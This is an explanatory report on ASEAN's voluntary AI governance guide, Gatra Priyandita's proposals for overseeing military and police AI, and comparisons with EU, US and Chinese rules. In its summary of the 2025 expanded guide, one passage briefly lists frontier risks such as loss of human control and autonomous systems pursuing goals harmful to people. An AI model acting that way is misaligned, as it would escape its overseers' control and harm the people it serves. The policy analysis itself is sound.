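# Gatra Priyandita on the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics and regional AI governance

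## What is the ASEAN guide, and who is Gatra Priyandita?

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (the ASEAN guide) recommends how organisations in Southeast Asia should design, develop and use artificial intelligence. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published it when the bloc had ten member states; Timor-Leste became the eleventh in October 2025. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the guide at a meeting that ended on 2 February 2024, according to *From Paper to Practice* (Fong, 2024), a study for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore. The guide is voluntary, and organisations that ignore it face no penalty. A supplement on generative AI (the expanded guide) followed in January 2025.

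Gatra Priyandita is a political scientist who works on cyber politics in emerging economies and on Southeast Asian security. Priyandita has an honours degree in Asia-Pacific security and a doctorate in political science, both from the Australian National University, according to the ANU Indonesia Institute's *Gatra Priyandita* page. The doctoral thesis was on Indonesia's response to the rise of China, according to New Mandala, a website on Southeast Asian affairs. As of August 2025, Priyandita was a senior analyst in the Cyber, Technology and Security Program of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, according to the author note in *Australia–Indonesia defence and security partnership* (Graham and Priyandita, 2025). Priyandita had earlier led an ASPI project on the theft of intellectual property by hacking, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Gatra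 Priyandita* page. Priyandita therefore came to AI from studying how states act toward one another online. In *When Regulating AI, ASEAN Should Remain Committed to Responsible Behaviour* (December 2024), Priyandita argued that the region's governments must also govern their own military and police use of AI.

### How ASEAN decides

ASEAN has no legislature. Its charter, which the members signed in 2007, makes consultation and consensus the basic rule for decisions and commits each member to stay out of the others' internal affairs. These rules make the bloc more inclined to issue advice than binding law. Every government must agree to a text, so it can be no stricter than the most reluctant member will accept. A regional body that inspected a bank in Manila or fined a ministry in Hanoi would also break the commitment not to interfere. A voluntary guide avoids both obstacles because a government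 can endorse it without committing to change its own laws. ASEAN still negotiates some binding agreements. In October 2025 the members substantially concluded negotiations on one, the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which they planned to sign in 2026.

ASEAN members' uneven capacity also favours a voluntary guide. By Fong's count, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had taken concrete steps towards national AI governance policies by mid-2024. Cambodia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Vietnam mentioned the subject in wider digital or AI plans, and Brunei and Laos had done neither. Fong concludes that a more ambitious regional text would not have suited these conditions, but warns that such a light approach could leave the guide without effect. The National Bureau of Asian Research (2025), an American research institute, also credits the voluntary approach with letting each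 country fit its rules to its own stage of development, but wants ASEAN to start considering binding rules. The ASEAN Business Advisory Council's *Advancing Responsible AI* quotes a speaker who sees no need for them. "We don't need a supranational authority," the speaker said, arguing that dialogue can bring the members' values into line without mandates.

### Scope and principles

ASEAN addresses the guide mainly to organisations that design or produce AI systems (developers) or put them to use (deployers). Academics and anyone else interested in AI may use it too, and two chapters are for policymakers. Its stated scope is "traditional AI technologies in commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". Traditional AI here means systems that mostly recommend, filter or predict, as opposed to generative systems, which produce new text or images.

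The rest of that sentence is less clear. Dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes, and the guide excludes it if the prefix "non-" applies to both terms but covers it if the prefix applies only to "military". A firm that sells the same drone navigation software to farmers and to an army could not tell from this wording whether the guide covers its product. Both readings exclude purely military systems. The scope sentence does not exclude policing, and the conclusion offers the guide to "government agencies" as well as companies, but no chapter deals with police work.

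The guide begins with seven principles. Its drafters drew on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, and most of the principles would be familiar to a reader of either.

| Principle | What ASEAN recommends |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Disclose when AI plays a part in a decision and explain the result in terms people can follow. An online shop, for instance, would tell customers that their purchase history shapes what they see. |
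| Fairness and equity | Test regularly for bias and correct it; train systems on data that represent the people they will affect. |
| Security and safety | Assess risks before release, defend against attacks such as the poisoning of training data, and let people step in. The driver of an autonomous car should be able to take back the wheel easily. |
| Human-centricity | Design for people's benefit, avoid interfaces that trick users into choices, and assess the effect on jobs. |
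| Privacy and data governance | Obey data protection law, collect no more data than necessary, and control who has access. |
| Accountability and integrity | Make deployers answerable for decisions their systems make; at a minimum, document errors and correct them. |
| Robustness and reliability | Test systems so that they perform consistently and cope with unexpected input. |

### From principles to procedure

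Most of the guide is a framework of procedures in four areas: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management, and communication with the people affected.

For internal governance, ASEAN suggests that a company set up a multidisciplinary ethics board or adapt its existing committees, define staff roles clearly, and send riskier projects to a more senior body, though small firms may do less. One of the guide's six case studies covers Aboitiz, a Philippine conglomerate with interests in banking, where a management committee must vet all AI-related processes and decisions.

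The level of human involvement depends on the estimated probability and severity of harm. A system that scores low on both may run with minimal intervention. One with high severity "and/or" high probability needs careful evaluation and tight human control. For systems in the medium band, people keep either full or supervisory control, depending on the system and the industry. Taken literally, the "and/or" leaves the medium band almost empty, since a high score on either scale puts a system in the top band. ASEAN gives no numerical thresholds and leaves each sector to define harm.

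These bands help determine which of three arrangements to use. With a human in the loop, the system only recommends and a person decides. With a human over the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no one can override it, as when a shopping site picks products to show. ASEAN generally recommends the first arrangement where severity and probability are both high. It also warns of automation bias, the habit of approving what a system recommends because it is usually right.

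Operations management covers defining the problem, collecting data, modelling, analysing results, and deploying and monitoring the system. Communication covers disclosure to users, complaint channels, and whether people may opt out.

An annex turns the guidance into a risk assessment template, which ASEAN adapted from a self-assessment guide by Singapore's data protection regulator. The template has 39 questions, 23 of them on operations, and each comes with suggestions and space for an answer. It has no score or pass mark. An organisation keeps the completed form for audits and in case someone challenges a decision.

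### A bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank wants to use AI to score applications for personal loans. ASEAN says predicting creditworthiness is one of the uses of AI that can perpetuate discrimination if organisations manage them badly, and Priyandita lists biased credit risk assessments among the AI failures already seen in Southeast Asia.

The bank starts by writing down its purpose, such as faster and more consistent decisions, and checks whether the expected benefits outweigh the costs of running the system responsibly. It probably already has a committee that reviews its financial models, and the guide allows it to expand that committee's role. Business staff are responsible for the lending rules and for checking that the system follows them, while technical staff are responsible for data, security and error handling.

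The bank then estimates the harm. A wrongful refusal can leave someone without a vehicle they need for work, or push them towards a moneylender. The guide's factors for severity include people's livelihoods, whether the harm is reversible, and whether the person has any recourse, so the bank might reasonably rate severity as high. If 20,000 people who would repay apply each year, and tests on past borrowers suggest the model would turn down 3 per cent of them, that is 600 wrongful refusals a year. The bank has to decide whether 3 per cent is a high probability, but under the "and/or" wording, high severity alone puts the system in the top band. The cautious choice is to keep a human in the loop, so that the model produces a score and its main reasons, and a loan officer decides.

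That officer has to be more than a signature. The guide expects the person in the loop to understand which factors drove the score and to take time over the judgement. The bank could record how often officers depart from the model's recommendation; a rate near zero might mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is looking. (This particular check is an illustration, and the guide does not prescribe it.)

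Another bank, one that offers small instant loans by phone, could reach a different conclusion. It might rate a refusal as minor because the customer can easily reverse it by applying again. The guide also lets organisations weigh whether involving a person is "operationally feasible", so the bank might argue that human review of every case is impractical and settle for supervision of an automatic system. The guide would allow this, and no regional body would review the choice.

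Once the bank has settled the level of control, it should keep ethnicity and gender from driving the score as far as it reasonably can, but use them in testing to see whether the model treats some groups worse than others. It also has to look for proxy bias, because a home district can stand in for ethnicity even after the bank has deleted the ethnicity column. Separate datasets for training, validation and testing help expose these patterns. After launch, the bank monitors the model for drift and retunes it when performance falls, because a model trained in good years may misjudge borrowers in a recession.

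The bank should tell applicants that AI took part in the decision and give them a way to correct wrong data about themselves. It can explain the decision with a counterfactual, such as the guide's example, "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". If the bank lets the system decide alone, ASEAN considers it reasonable to offer applicants human review where the decision may affect them significantly.

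By the end, the bank would have a file containing the completed template with its reasons for the risk rating, a record of where the data came from and how staff changed them, notes on how it trained and chose the model, the results of the bias tests, and the monitoring plan with the thresholds that trigger action. National laws, such as the data protection acts of Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore, still apply alongside the guide, and any penalty for mishandling an applicant's data would come from such laws.

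### Advice to governments

ASEAN makes five recommendations to national governments: train workers, support start-ups and the wider AI industry, fund research, promote software tools that help businesses apply the guide, and teach citizens about the benefits and risks of AI. It suggests measures such as grants, open government data and test environments where researchers can try out products under supervision. None of the five main recommendations is to pass an AI law or set up a regulator. ASEAN emphasises spreading the technology, and treats responsible use as a condition of public trust.

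ASEAN makes three proposals at the regional level. The first is a working group on AI governance, with representatives of every member, that would help countries adopt the guide and suggest updates to it. The second is a compendium of examples from organisations that have put the guide into practice, and the third is an adaptation of the guide to generative AI.

### The expanded guide of January 2025

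That adaptation took about a year. ASEAN wrote the expanded guide for a narrower readership, policymakers, and it recommends what the bloc could do together without advising individual governments. It starts from six risks already named in the 2024 text: plausible-sounding mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, infringement of intellectual property, leaks of private data, and inherited bias.

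The recommendations cover nine policy areas: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (showing where media came from), research on safety and alignment, and AI for public good. Under accountability, for example, ASEAN suggests a voluntary framework modelled on cloud computing, where providers and customers divide responsibilities in advance. Under incident reporting, it proposes a common understanding of what an incident is and how to track one, with no duty to report.

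The most distinctive proposals concern language and culture. Leading models perform worse in the region's languages, and the expanded guide describes local attempts to fix this. They include Vietnam's PhoGPT, trained on more than 102 billion words of Vietnamese text, and Singapore's SEA-LION, which supports eleven languages. ASEAN wants shared datasets to improve such models and regional benchmarks to test them. As a consensus body, it can do this work without telling any member how to regulate.

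ASEAN gives frontier risks, meaning those from highly advanced systems, a single page under the heading "for Future Consideration". It lists help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, loss of human control, and autonomous systems that pursue goals harmful to people, along with longer-term effects on jobs, privacy and energy use. It also reports a broad consensus that then-current technology could not pose a risk of loss of control. That judgement dates from January 2025, before AI agents could regularly finish a day's skilled work unaided, and it has become outdated faster than the rest of the document. ASEAN responds to these risks with modest proposals that members share safety research and that any national AI safety institutes talk to one another.

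The expanded guide supplements the 2024 text, so the earlier definitions and recommendations still apply unless the new document specifies otherwise. ASEAN called the original a "living document" to be reviewed periodically, but set no review date. It is unclear whether ASEAN has revised either text since January 2025.

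## What does Priyandita say ASEAN governments must add?

*When Regulating AI, ASEAN Should Remain Committed to Responsible Behaviour* is about soldiers and police, for whom the ASEAN guide has almost no advice. The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute library catalogue lists Priyandita's article under December 2024, ten months after the guide came out and about two months before ASEAN's defence ministers adopted their own statement on AI.

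Priyandita concludes that Southeast Asian governments must make sure that their own security services do not misuse AI, as well as asking for restraint abroad. Priyandita's examples from wars elsewhere are Israel's target-finding system The Gospel and Ukraine's use of AI to mine battlefield data. Governments have responded with a series of summits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Southeast Asian states have called for legal and normative limits. Those same states are adopting AI in their own armed forces and police, and they have subscribed in principle to UN norms on responsible behaviour in cyberspace.

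Part of this argument is that a government that ignores its own advice will find it harder to persuade others. This is plausible but untested, as Priyandita cites no case in which another country dismissed an ASEAN position because of how a member's police behaved. The other part concerns harm to people in the region, and it would apply even to a government with no interest in diplomacy.

### Military and police AI in the region

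Singapore is furthest ahead in military AI. Its armed forces showed autonomous ground vehicles and drones at a 2023 exercise in the United States. It is also developing autonomous submarines and other maritime systems, some with Australia. It uses AI in training, logistics and intelligence. Indonesia, which Priyandita places far behind, has acquired 13 AI-enabled long-range radars from Thales and 12 surveillance drones from Turkish Aerospace.

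Both countries have since gone further, according to Modern Diplomacy's *From Malacca to the Sulu Sea, AI is rewriting maritime security*. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Singapore's defence technology agency had contracted the American company Oracle for "isolated" cloud and AI services. Indonesia's Elang Hitam, a domestically built drone that can fly for 24 hours, first flew in mid-2025.

Priyandita also describes Thai police exploring AI for the Immigration Bureau's biometric identification system, and working with Bangkok's city government on cameras that detect and identify pickpockets. The Philippine police chief was considering a five-year plan for AI in "smart policing". Priyandita expects smart city projects to speed up police use of AI, because they often involve installing sensors and collecting biometric data.

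These examples show that the region's security forces want AI, but give less evidence of how they use it. Some involve purchases, and others only interest. Priyandita's regional evidence of bias, such as flawed speech and image recognition, includes no example from a named army or police force. Most of the harms in the article are therefore forecasts, though reasonable ones.

One risk is that biased recognition will fall hardest on ethnic minorities, whom the training data may represent badly. Another is mass surveillance, which Priyandita warns could deepen existing inequalities and lead to new forms of oppression. In wartime, the risk is that people will be less involved in collecting data, analysing them and deciding what to do. An intelligence officer who sees only a system's conclusion has little chance of catching an error in the images behind it. If an attack then kills the wrong people,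 it is also hard to say who should be held responsible.

### The four proposals

Priyandita wants governments to write specific rules on human agency, above all for the use of force, because general principles such as privacy are not enough. An air defence crew, for example, needs to know whether an operator must approve each shot or may approve a class of targets in advance. He also wants officials to work with the armed forces and police to keep each use of AI consistent with the country's obligations under international law.

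Priyandita also proposes active oversight from outside the security services. Politicians would engage more with AI, particularly on privacy and data protection, and civil society and experts would take part too. Experts would help governments develop "indigenous principles" that suit national values and still hold security agencies to high standards of accountability and transparency.

Governments also have to defend their security services against other people's AI. Priyandita argues that large language models help states and criminals break into networks, and that armies and police are prime targets. The Philippine defence forces have already banned apps that use AI to generate personal portraits. The other proposals, for rules and oversight, are meant to protect the public from the security services.

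Priyandita's last proposal is for ASEAN governments to begin regional talks on military and police AI, share what they have learned about oversight, and tell one another how they use the technology. Diplomats call this a confidence-building measure. If a navy has told its neighbours that its patrol drones are unarmed and under human supervision, they are less likely to mistake a drone that strays off course for an attack. Priyandita wants experts and civil society to join these talks too.

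### The cyber norms as a model

Priyandita takes the idea of responsible behaviour from the 11 voluntary UN cyber norms, which a UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 and the General Assembly endorsed the same year. Among other things, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts online, and they should cooperate to make the use of information technology more secure. In 2018, ASEAN became the first regional organisation to subscribe to all 11, though only "in principle". ASEAN (2023) records in its cybersecurity strategy for 2021 to 2025 that telecommunications and cybersecurity ministers did this at an informal conference, but ministers with those portfolios do not usually command an army or a police force.

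The analogy has some force because AI, like hacking, changes faster than governments can negotiate treaties, and an agreed list of norms gives officials and critics something to cite. But the cyber norms cover a different kind of conduct. The Stimson Center's *Fostering Cyber Accountability in Southeast Asia* describes them as focused on peacetime, which leaves out the battlefield decisions that worry Priyandita most. Most of them also concern what states do to one another or allow others to do from their territory. One norm does apply directly at home, since under it states should respect UN resolutions on human rights online and on privacy. It would have been the best way to connect the norms to police surveillance, but Priyandita's article does not mention it.

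ASEAN's record on the norms is mixed. It took six years to produce a checklist for putting them into practice, which members completed at a conference in October 2024. They also launched a regional computer emergency response team there, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore and ASEAN Member States Deepen Commitment to Enhance Collective Cybersecurity* (2024). The checklist (ASEAN, 2025) breaks each norm into steps on policy, operations, technology, law and diplomacy. For example, a government preparing for a cyberattack might set up a response team, write playbooks for the team and decide in advance how to judge who was responsible. However, states "do not need to implement all steps". The checklist lists cybersecurity agencies and the ministries for justice, home affairs and foreign affairs as suggested reviewers of the steps, but no defence ministry.

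Changes in conduct are harder to find. *Southeast Asia's Cybersecurity Trajectory Beyond the UN OEWG* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that scam centres still operate in several Southeast Asian countries despite the norm on misuse of territory, and mentions allegations that local authorities overlook them for personal gain. By November 2025, only two ASEAN members, Singapore and Thailand, had published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace. Most members now have national cybersecurity strategies, but Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines published their first ones before ASEAN subscribed to the norms, so the norms cannot explain those.

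Priyandita has become more demanding on this point. In *After the Checklist*, Priyandita (2026) calls the checklist a genuine achievement but doubts that knowledge of the norms has spread beyond cyber agencies to defence ministries and the operators of critical infrastructure. ASEAN (2026) had issued a new cybersecurity cooperation strategy the month before, yet Priyandita found no shared process for deciding when a state has breached a norm. "Norms without a credible prospect of accountability are cheap," Priyandita writes, "and adversaries know it." Priyandita proposes that members develop a collective ability to identify who carried out an attack. They would begin by pooling forensic skills, practise on attacks by criminals and proxy groups, and let a few willing states go first.

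This later commentary exposes a weakness in the 2024 analogy. When a foreign state hacks a ministry, the victim has a reason to complain and may be able to retaliate, although proving who did it is difficult. Better forensics would not help against a police force that misuses its own cameras, because everyone already knows who runs them. No other government has been harmed, and few would risk a quarrel over it. The people who suffer need a court, a legislature, an inspector or a newspaper that can hold the police to account.

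A voluntary norm can restrain a security service if someone in its own country turns it into an order, a law or a condition on the budget. The Philippine ban on portrait apps shows how quickly a military can act when it sees a threat to itself, but it is less likely to accept limits voluntarily when they protect other people. Oversight is therefore the most important of the four proposals, and also the hardest to apply across ASEAN. Vietnam and Laos are one-party states, Brunei has no elected legislature, and Myanmar's armed forces seized power in 2021. Priyandita does not explain who would oversee the security services in such countries.

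### Bangkok's pickpocket cameras

The Bangkok cameras illustrate what the proposals might add to the ASEAN guide. In *AI rules needed in ASEAN, experts say*, Sarmiento (2023) reported for China Daily that the city government had launched an AI-powered camera network by July 2023. Priyandita does not explain how the pickpocket system works. It might flag suspicious movements, compare faces with a list of known offenders, or do both.

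Suppose it compares faces. Imagine that 200,000 people pass the cameras in a day, that 20 of them are on the list, and that the system spots 18 of those. If it also wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it produces about 200 false alerts. Only about one alert in twelve would then be correct, even though the system rarely makes a mistake about any particular person. If the error rate were three times as high for a minority that makes up a tenth of the crowd, that minority would receive a quarter of the false alerts. (All these numbers are invented, since the point is only how the arithmetic works.)

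The ASEAN guide would help with some of this. A wrongful arrest is a severe harm, so an organisation following the guide would probably have an officer check each alert before anyone acts on it. It would also test the system for bias and keep records of errors. The guide is much less useful on the questions particular to policing:

- Does a person need a conviction to go on the list, or is an officer's suspicion enough?
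- How long may the police keep images of people who have done nothing?
- May they later use the same cameras to identify people at a protest?
- Who hears a complaint, and can that body order the police to stop?

Much of the guide's advice on communication is written for dealings with customers, such as a bank's borrowers, who can ask for an explanation or go to a competitor. Commuters can't avoid AI systems that governments use on public streets. National law may not protect them either. Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act, for example, exempts the operations of public authorities responsible for state security and public safety.

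Under Priyandita's proposal on human agency, Thai officials would write down what an officer must do between an alert and an arrest. They might decide that an alert never justifies a search by itself, or that two officers must compare the images. They would also have to make sure the system complies with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Thailand has joined and which forbids arbitrary interference with privacy.

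Oversight would require figures, so a parliamentary committee could ask each year how many alerts the cameras produced, how many people the police stopped, and how many of those people had done nothing wrong. Outside experts could check whether mistakes fell more heavily on some groups. The city government and the national police share the project, so someone would first have to decide which of them is accountable for errors.

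The proposal on AI-enabled attacks concerns the danger that an intruder could get into the network and follow a judge or a journalist across the city, or quietly remove a name from the list. Regional exchange would let Bangkok share its results with the Philippine police, who could learn the real rate of false alerts before buying a similar system.

These proposals would improve on the guide, but Priyandita says more about who should make and check the rules than about what the rules should contain. Priyandita does not propose a time limit for keeping images or specify which offences are serious enough to justify scanning a crowd. If the Thai parliament approved using the cameras at protests, the proposals would not clearly rule it out. International human rights law might rule it out, depending on how the police used the cameras.

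### The sovereignty objection

Priyandita concedes that even starting this conversation will be hard "in a region where sovereignty is paramount". ASEAN's charter protects its members' internal affairs, and few of these are more sensitive than how a government polices its citizens. Armies also have reason to stay silent, since a neighbour that knows what a system can do may learn how to defeat it.

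This objection to the proposals in principle is weaker than it looks. A government can adopt parliamentary oversight, better defences and rules on human agency on its own. Only the regional talks involve ASEAN, and there Priyandita asks for an exchange of information, without inspectors or penalties. A state that joined would give up very little sovereignty.

The objection is stronger as a prediction. Any code for the whole bloc would need the consent of the governments with the most to hide. Myanmar is the clearest example. In October 2025, ASEAN's defence ministers were still calling for full implementation of the peace plan for Myanmar that the bloc's leaders had agreed in 2021. If ASEAN cannot get Myanmar's army to stop a war, it is unlikely to get the army to disclose its software. Brigadier General Win Bo, an officer from Myanmar, made a milder version of this point in August 2025.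 NADI's *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) records Win Bo as saying that the tradition of consensus and non-interference preserves unity but can slow the adoption of strong AI security strategies.

ASEAN members sometimes let each other observe their conduct. In the Kuala Lumpur declaration of October 2025, ASEAN (2025) welcomed terms of reference for a team from member states to observe a ceasefire between Cambodia and Thailand. The ministers also praised existing guidelines for encounters between military aircraft and for contact at sea, which aim to prevent accidents and misunderstandings. Similar guidelines for drones would be a modest next step. They would not help a commuter in Bangkok, because they would not limit how governments treat their own citizens. Governments find such limits harder to accept than measures to reassure each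 other.

### What the defence ministers have done since

The conversation that Priyandita wanted began soon after the article. ASEAN's defence ministers adopted a joint statement on AI in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). They acknowledged that members' armed forces were already incorporating AI, and named an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. There is no sign that Priyandita's article influenced them, though the two texts overlap.

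| Priyandita's proposal | What the ministers agreed |
|---|---|
| Rules on human agency and international law | Promote responsible use consistent with international humanitarian law, and ensure that accountability "can never be transferred to machines". They did not specify which decisions need a person. |
| Oversight by parliament, civil society and experts | No commitment. |
| Defence against AI-enabled attacks | Build shared knowledge of AI through existing cyber defence bodies. They set no measures against particular attacks. |
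| Regional exchange | Share best practices and lessons, train together and do joint research. This covers defence establishments, not police. |

The ministers came closest to agreeing with Priyandita on human control. In the preamble to their statement, they recognise the need for safeguards, including "human judgement and control over the use of force", consistent with each state's legal obligations. But the commitments that follow omit that phrase and focus more on building members' AI capabilities than on limiting their use. In the Modern Diplomacy article, Apoorba Banerjee calls the statement "a floor, not a ceiling" and suggests an annex with a minimum human role in releasing weapons, logs of what each AI system did, and hotlines for incidents.

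Defence researchers and officers from nine member states reached a similar view that August, at the meeting in Thailand where Win Bo spoke. The representative from Brunei found notable gaps in the ministers' statement, including a lack of comprehensive governance and ethical safeguards. Participants noted that most AI initiatives in ASEAN dealt with civilian uses. Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman, a researcher from Singapore, attributed this to ASEAN's structure, in which the working group on AI governance belongs to the economic side and the defence ministers to the political and security side. Faizal recommended that the working group and the ministers start talking to each other.

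The meeting advised the ministers to develop a code of responsible military AI in line with international humanitarian law and the ASEAN guide. One Indonesian delegate wanted the code to be binding. NADI is an advisory network, so the ministers did not have to follow its advice. Two months later, in Kuala Lumpur, they welcomed their February statement and adopted guidelines and a roadmap for a cyber defence network, but did not adopt an AI code.

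The Philippines then took over the chair and listed AI among its defence priorities for 2026, according to The Star's *Philippines aims to push for practical defence cooperation for Asean members* (2025). The ministers and their counterparts from eight partner countries, including China and the United States, finished their meetings in Cebu on 29 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026) reports that they discussed regional security and practical cooperation but mentions no new step on AI, and it is unclear whether they agreed on one. Singapore, the member with the most advanced military AI, now chairs the defence meetings and will chair ASEAN in 2027.

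## How does the voluntary guide compare with EU, US and Chinese rules?

Neither the defence ministers' statement nor the ASEAN guide creates enforceable duties, but the European Union, the United States and China all have binding rules for at least some civilian uses of AI. Priyandita's 2024 article does not compare the guide with those rules, so this comparison draws on the laws themselves and on other analysts. The bank described earlier is a useful case for comparing the systems, because its model would wrongly refuse about 600 creditworthy loan applicants a year under any of them.

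| Rules in December 2026 | Who must comply | What triggers a duty | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN guide | No one | Nothing | No one | None |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them | The use: a few are illegal, and a list of high-risk ones carries detailed duties | National regulators, and the EU's AI Office for some general-purpose AI | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |
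| United States | Depends on the law: lenders, chip exporters, the largest AI developers | Refusing someone credit, exporting a controlled chip, training a very large model | Federal regulators, the Commerce Department, state attorneys general | Damages and fines; prison for wilful export violations |
| China | Providers of particular AI services, and organisations that handle personal data | Offering generative AI to the public, or making automated decisions about people | The Cyberspace Administration of China and sector regulators | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for serious breaches of data protection law |

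### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the best-known example of risk-based regulation, in which systems that could do more harm face stricter rules. It bans some uses, such as social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, apps that make realistic nude images of people without their consent. Cooley, a law firm, notes that the Act also binds foreign companies if they sell AI in the EU or if people there use what their systems produce. For example, a Singaporean firm that sells a credit model to a bank in Madrid would have to comply.

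The EU's AI Act lists scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The company that builds the model must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and certify that the system meets the Act's requirements. A bank that uses the model must put trained staff in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A bank that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

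Before using the system, the bank must also assess its effect on applicants' fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, it must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will supervise it, and what the bank will do if the harm occurs. A conscientious bank that followed the ASEAN guide would record much the same things, including its 600 wrongful refusals, and keep the record on file, but the European bank must send its results to a regulator. Its applicants can complain to that regulator and have a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*.

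Most of this does not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore moved the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use on that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a bank could install a model in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years. But credit models need regular retuning, and regulators will have to decide how much retuning counts as a significant change.

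Until then, European applicants rely mainly on data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The rule would still apply to a bank whose loan officer signs whatever the model recommends.

An ASEAN copy of the Act would restrict only some of the security services that concern Priyandita. The Act exempts AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a copy would leave armies as free to use AI as they are now. It does cover the police, who may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a listed serious crime. Bangkok's cameras might match faces live to find pickpockets, which would be illegal in the EU because pickpocketing is not on that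 list.

### The United States

*Beyond the Matrix*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the American approach as decentralised and led by the executive branch, with no general federal AI law. The best-known federal text, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary, like the ASEAN guide.

An American bank still has binding duties, because older laws apply whatever technology it uses. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending. A bank that refuses an application generally has 30 days to notify the applicant, who is entitled to the specific reasons. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the required score is not enough. Each of the 600 could find out what counted against them, and so could everyone the model refused correctly. Banking regulators enforce the law, and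 applicants can sue for their losses plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages. But the bank does not have to send anyone an assessment of the model before using it, which a European bank will have to do.

State laws add to this unevenly. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI in lending and other important decisions, but legislators postponed it to June 2026, and it is unclear in what form it applies now. California's law on frontier AI binds only developers of the most powerful models, so a bank that buys an ordinary credit model has no duties under it.

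The US federal rules that matter most in Southeast Asia are export controls, which require companies to get a licence before exporting certain advanced chips. CSIS cites a June 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation into Chinese engineers who took hard drives of training data to Malaysia and trained models there on restricted American chips. The US government then considered tighter limits on chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand. These controls govern access to computing power and don't address whether a bank in Kuala Lumpur treats its borrowers fairly.

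### China

China has no single AI law comparable to the EU's. It has separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, an approach that Permadi (2026) calls state-led and sectoral in *Cross-country artificial intelligence policy mapping*. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

A scoring model that produces only a number falls outside China's generative AI rules. The bank's main duties come from the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. Before automating decisions, the bank must assess the effect on applicants' personal information, and it must keep the report for at least three years. Applicants can demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, and can refuse a decision made by automated means alone. On paper, a borrower refused a loan in Shanghai can therefore insist on a human decision, but the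 ASEAN guide gives a borrower in Manila no such right.

If the bank added a public chatbot to explain refusals, China's 2023 measures on generative AI would apply to it. Providers must use lawful training data and, if the service could influence public opinion, pass a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the authorities. They must also ensure that the output upholds "core socialist values". A government that copied the measures would therefore adopt rules that shield the state from criticism along with those that protect users from companies. *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, published on Fulcrum, the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute's commentary site, finds that Chinese AI principles have gained little traction in the region compared with European and American ones.

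### Why ASEAN chose a voluntary guide

ASEAN's rules on consensus and non-interference made a binding text unlikely, but its members also had other reasons for avoiding one. Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* gave an early account of these reasons in October 2023, after its reporters saw a confidential draft of the guide. EU officials had toured Asia that year to persuade governments to adopt rules like their own, but the draft had no category of unacceptable risk, asked companies to take cultural differences into account, and left the details to companies and local regulators.

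Senior officials from three ASEAN countries told Reuters that the EU had moved too quickly, before anyone fully understood the technology's harms and benefits. "We still want innovation," one of them said. The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk AI, which partly supports the officials' view on timing, but it has kept the substance of those rules. Reuters also pointed to Japan and South Korea as countries with a similarly relaxed approach, though South Korea has since passed a binding AI law.

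ASEAN sent the draft guide to Meta, IBM and Google for comment. Stephen Braim, IBM's vice president for government affairs in Asia, was pleased that it aligned closely with the NIST framework, and other technology executives liked the lower compliance burden. Their approval shows that the result suited them but not that they caused it, since the governments had their own reasons for wanting it. According to a London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2024), the guide puts the region's development first and picks no side among the global powers. ASEAN (2024) calls the guide "market-driven" in its business bulletin and describes most members' own rules as soft and voluntary too.

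ASEAN members differ widely in capacity, which also stood in the way of a common law. CSIS cites a ranking of governments' readiness for AI that puts Singapore 2nd in the world, Laos 137th and Myanmar 143rd. Fulcrum reports that Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste still had no personal data protection law in early 2026, and that only about a third of people in Timor-Leste used the internet in 2023. A duty to audit credit models would have little effect in a country where no regulator could evaluate the audits.

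### Is a voluntary guide enough?

Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) argues that without binding regional rules, ASEAN will struggle to align its members' responses to cross-border risks such as AI-driven disinformation and cyberattacks. It recommends learning from the EU's risk categories. CSIS adds that a patchwork of national rules lets outsiders exploit the weakest, citing the Malaysian data centres. That example is weaker than it looks, because a regional version of the EU's Act would regulate how organisations use AI on people and would not have stopped the engineers from renting computers.

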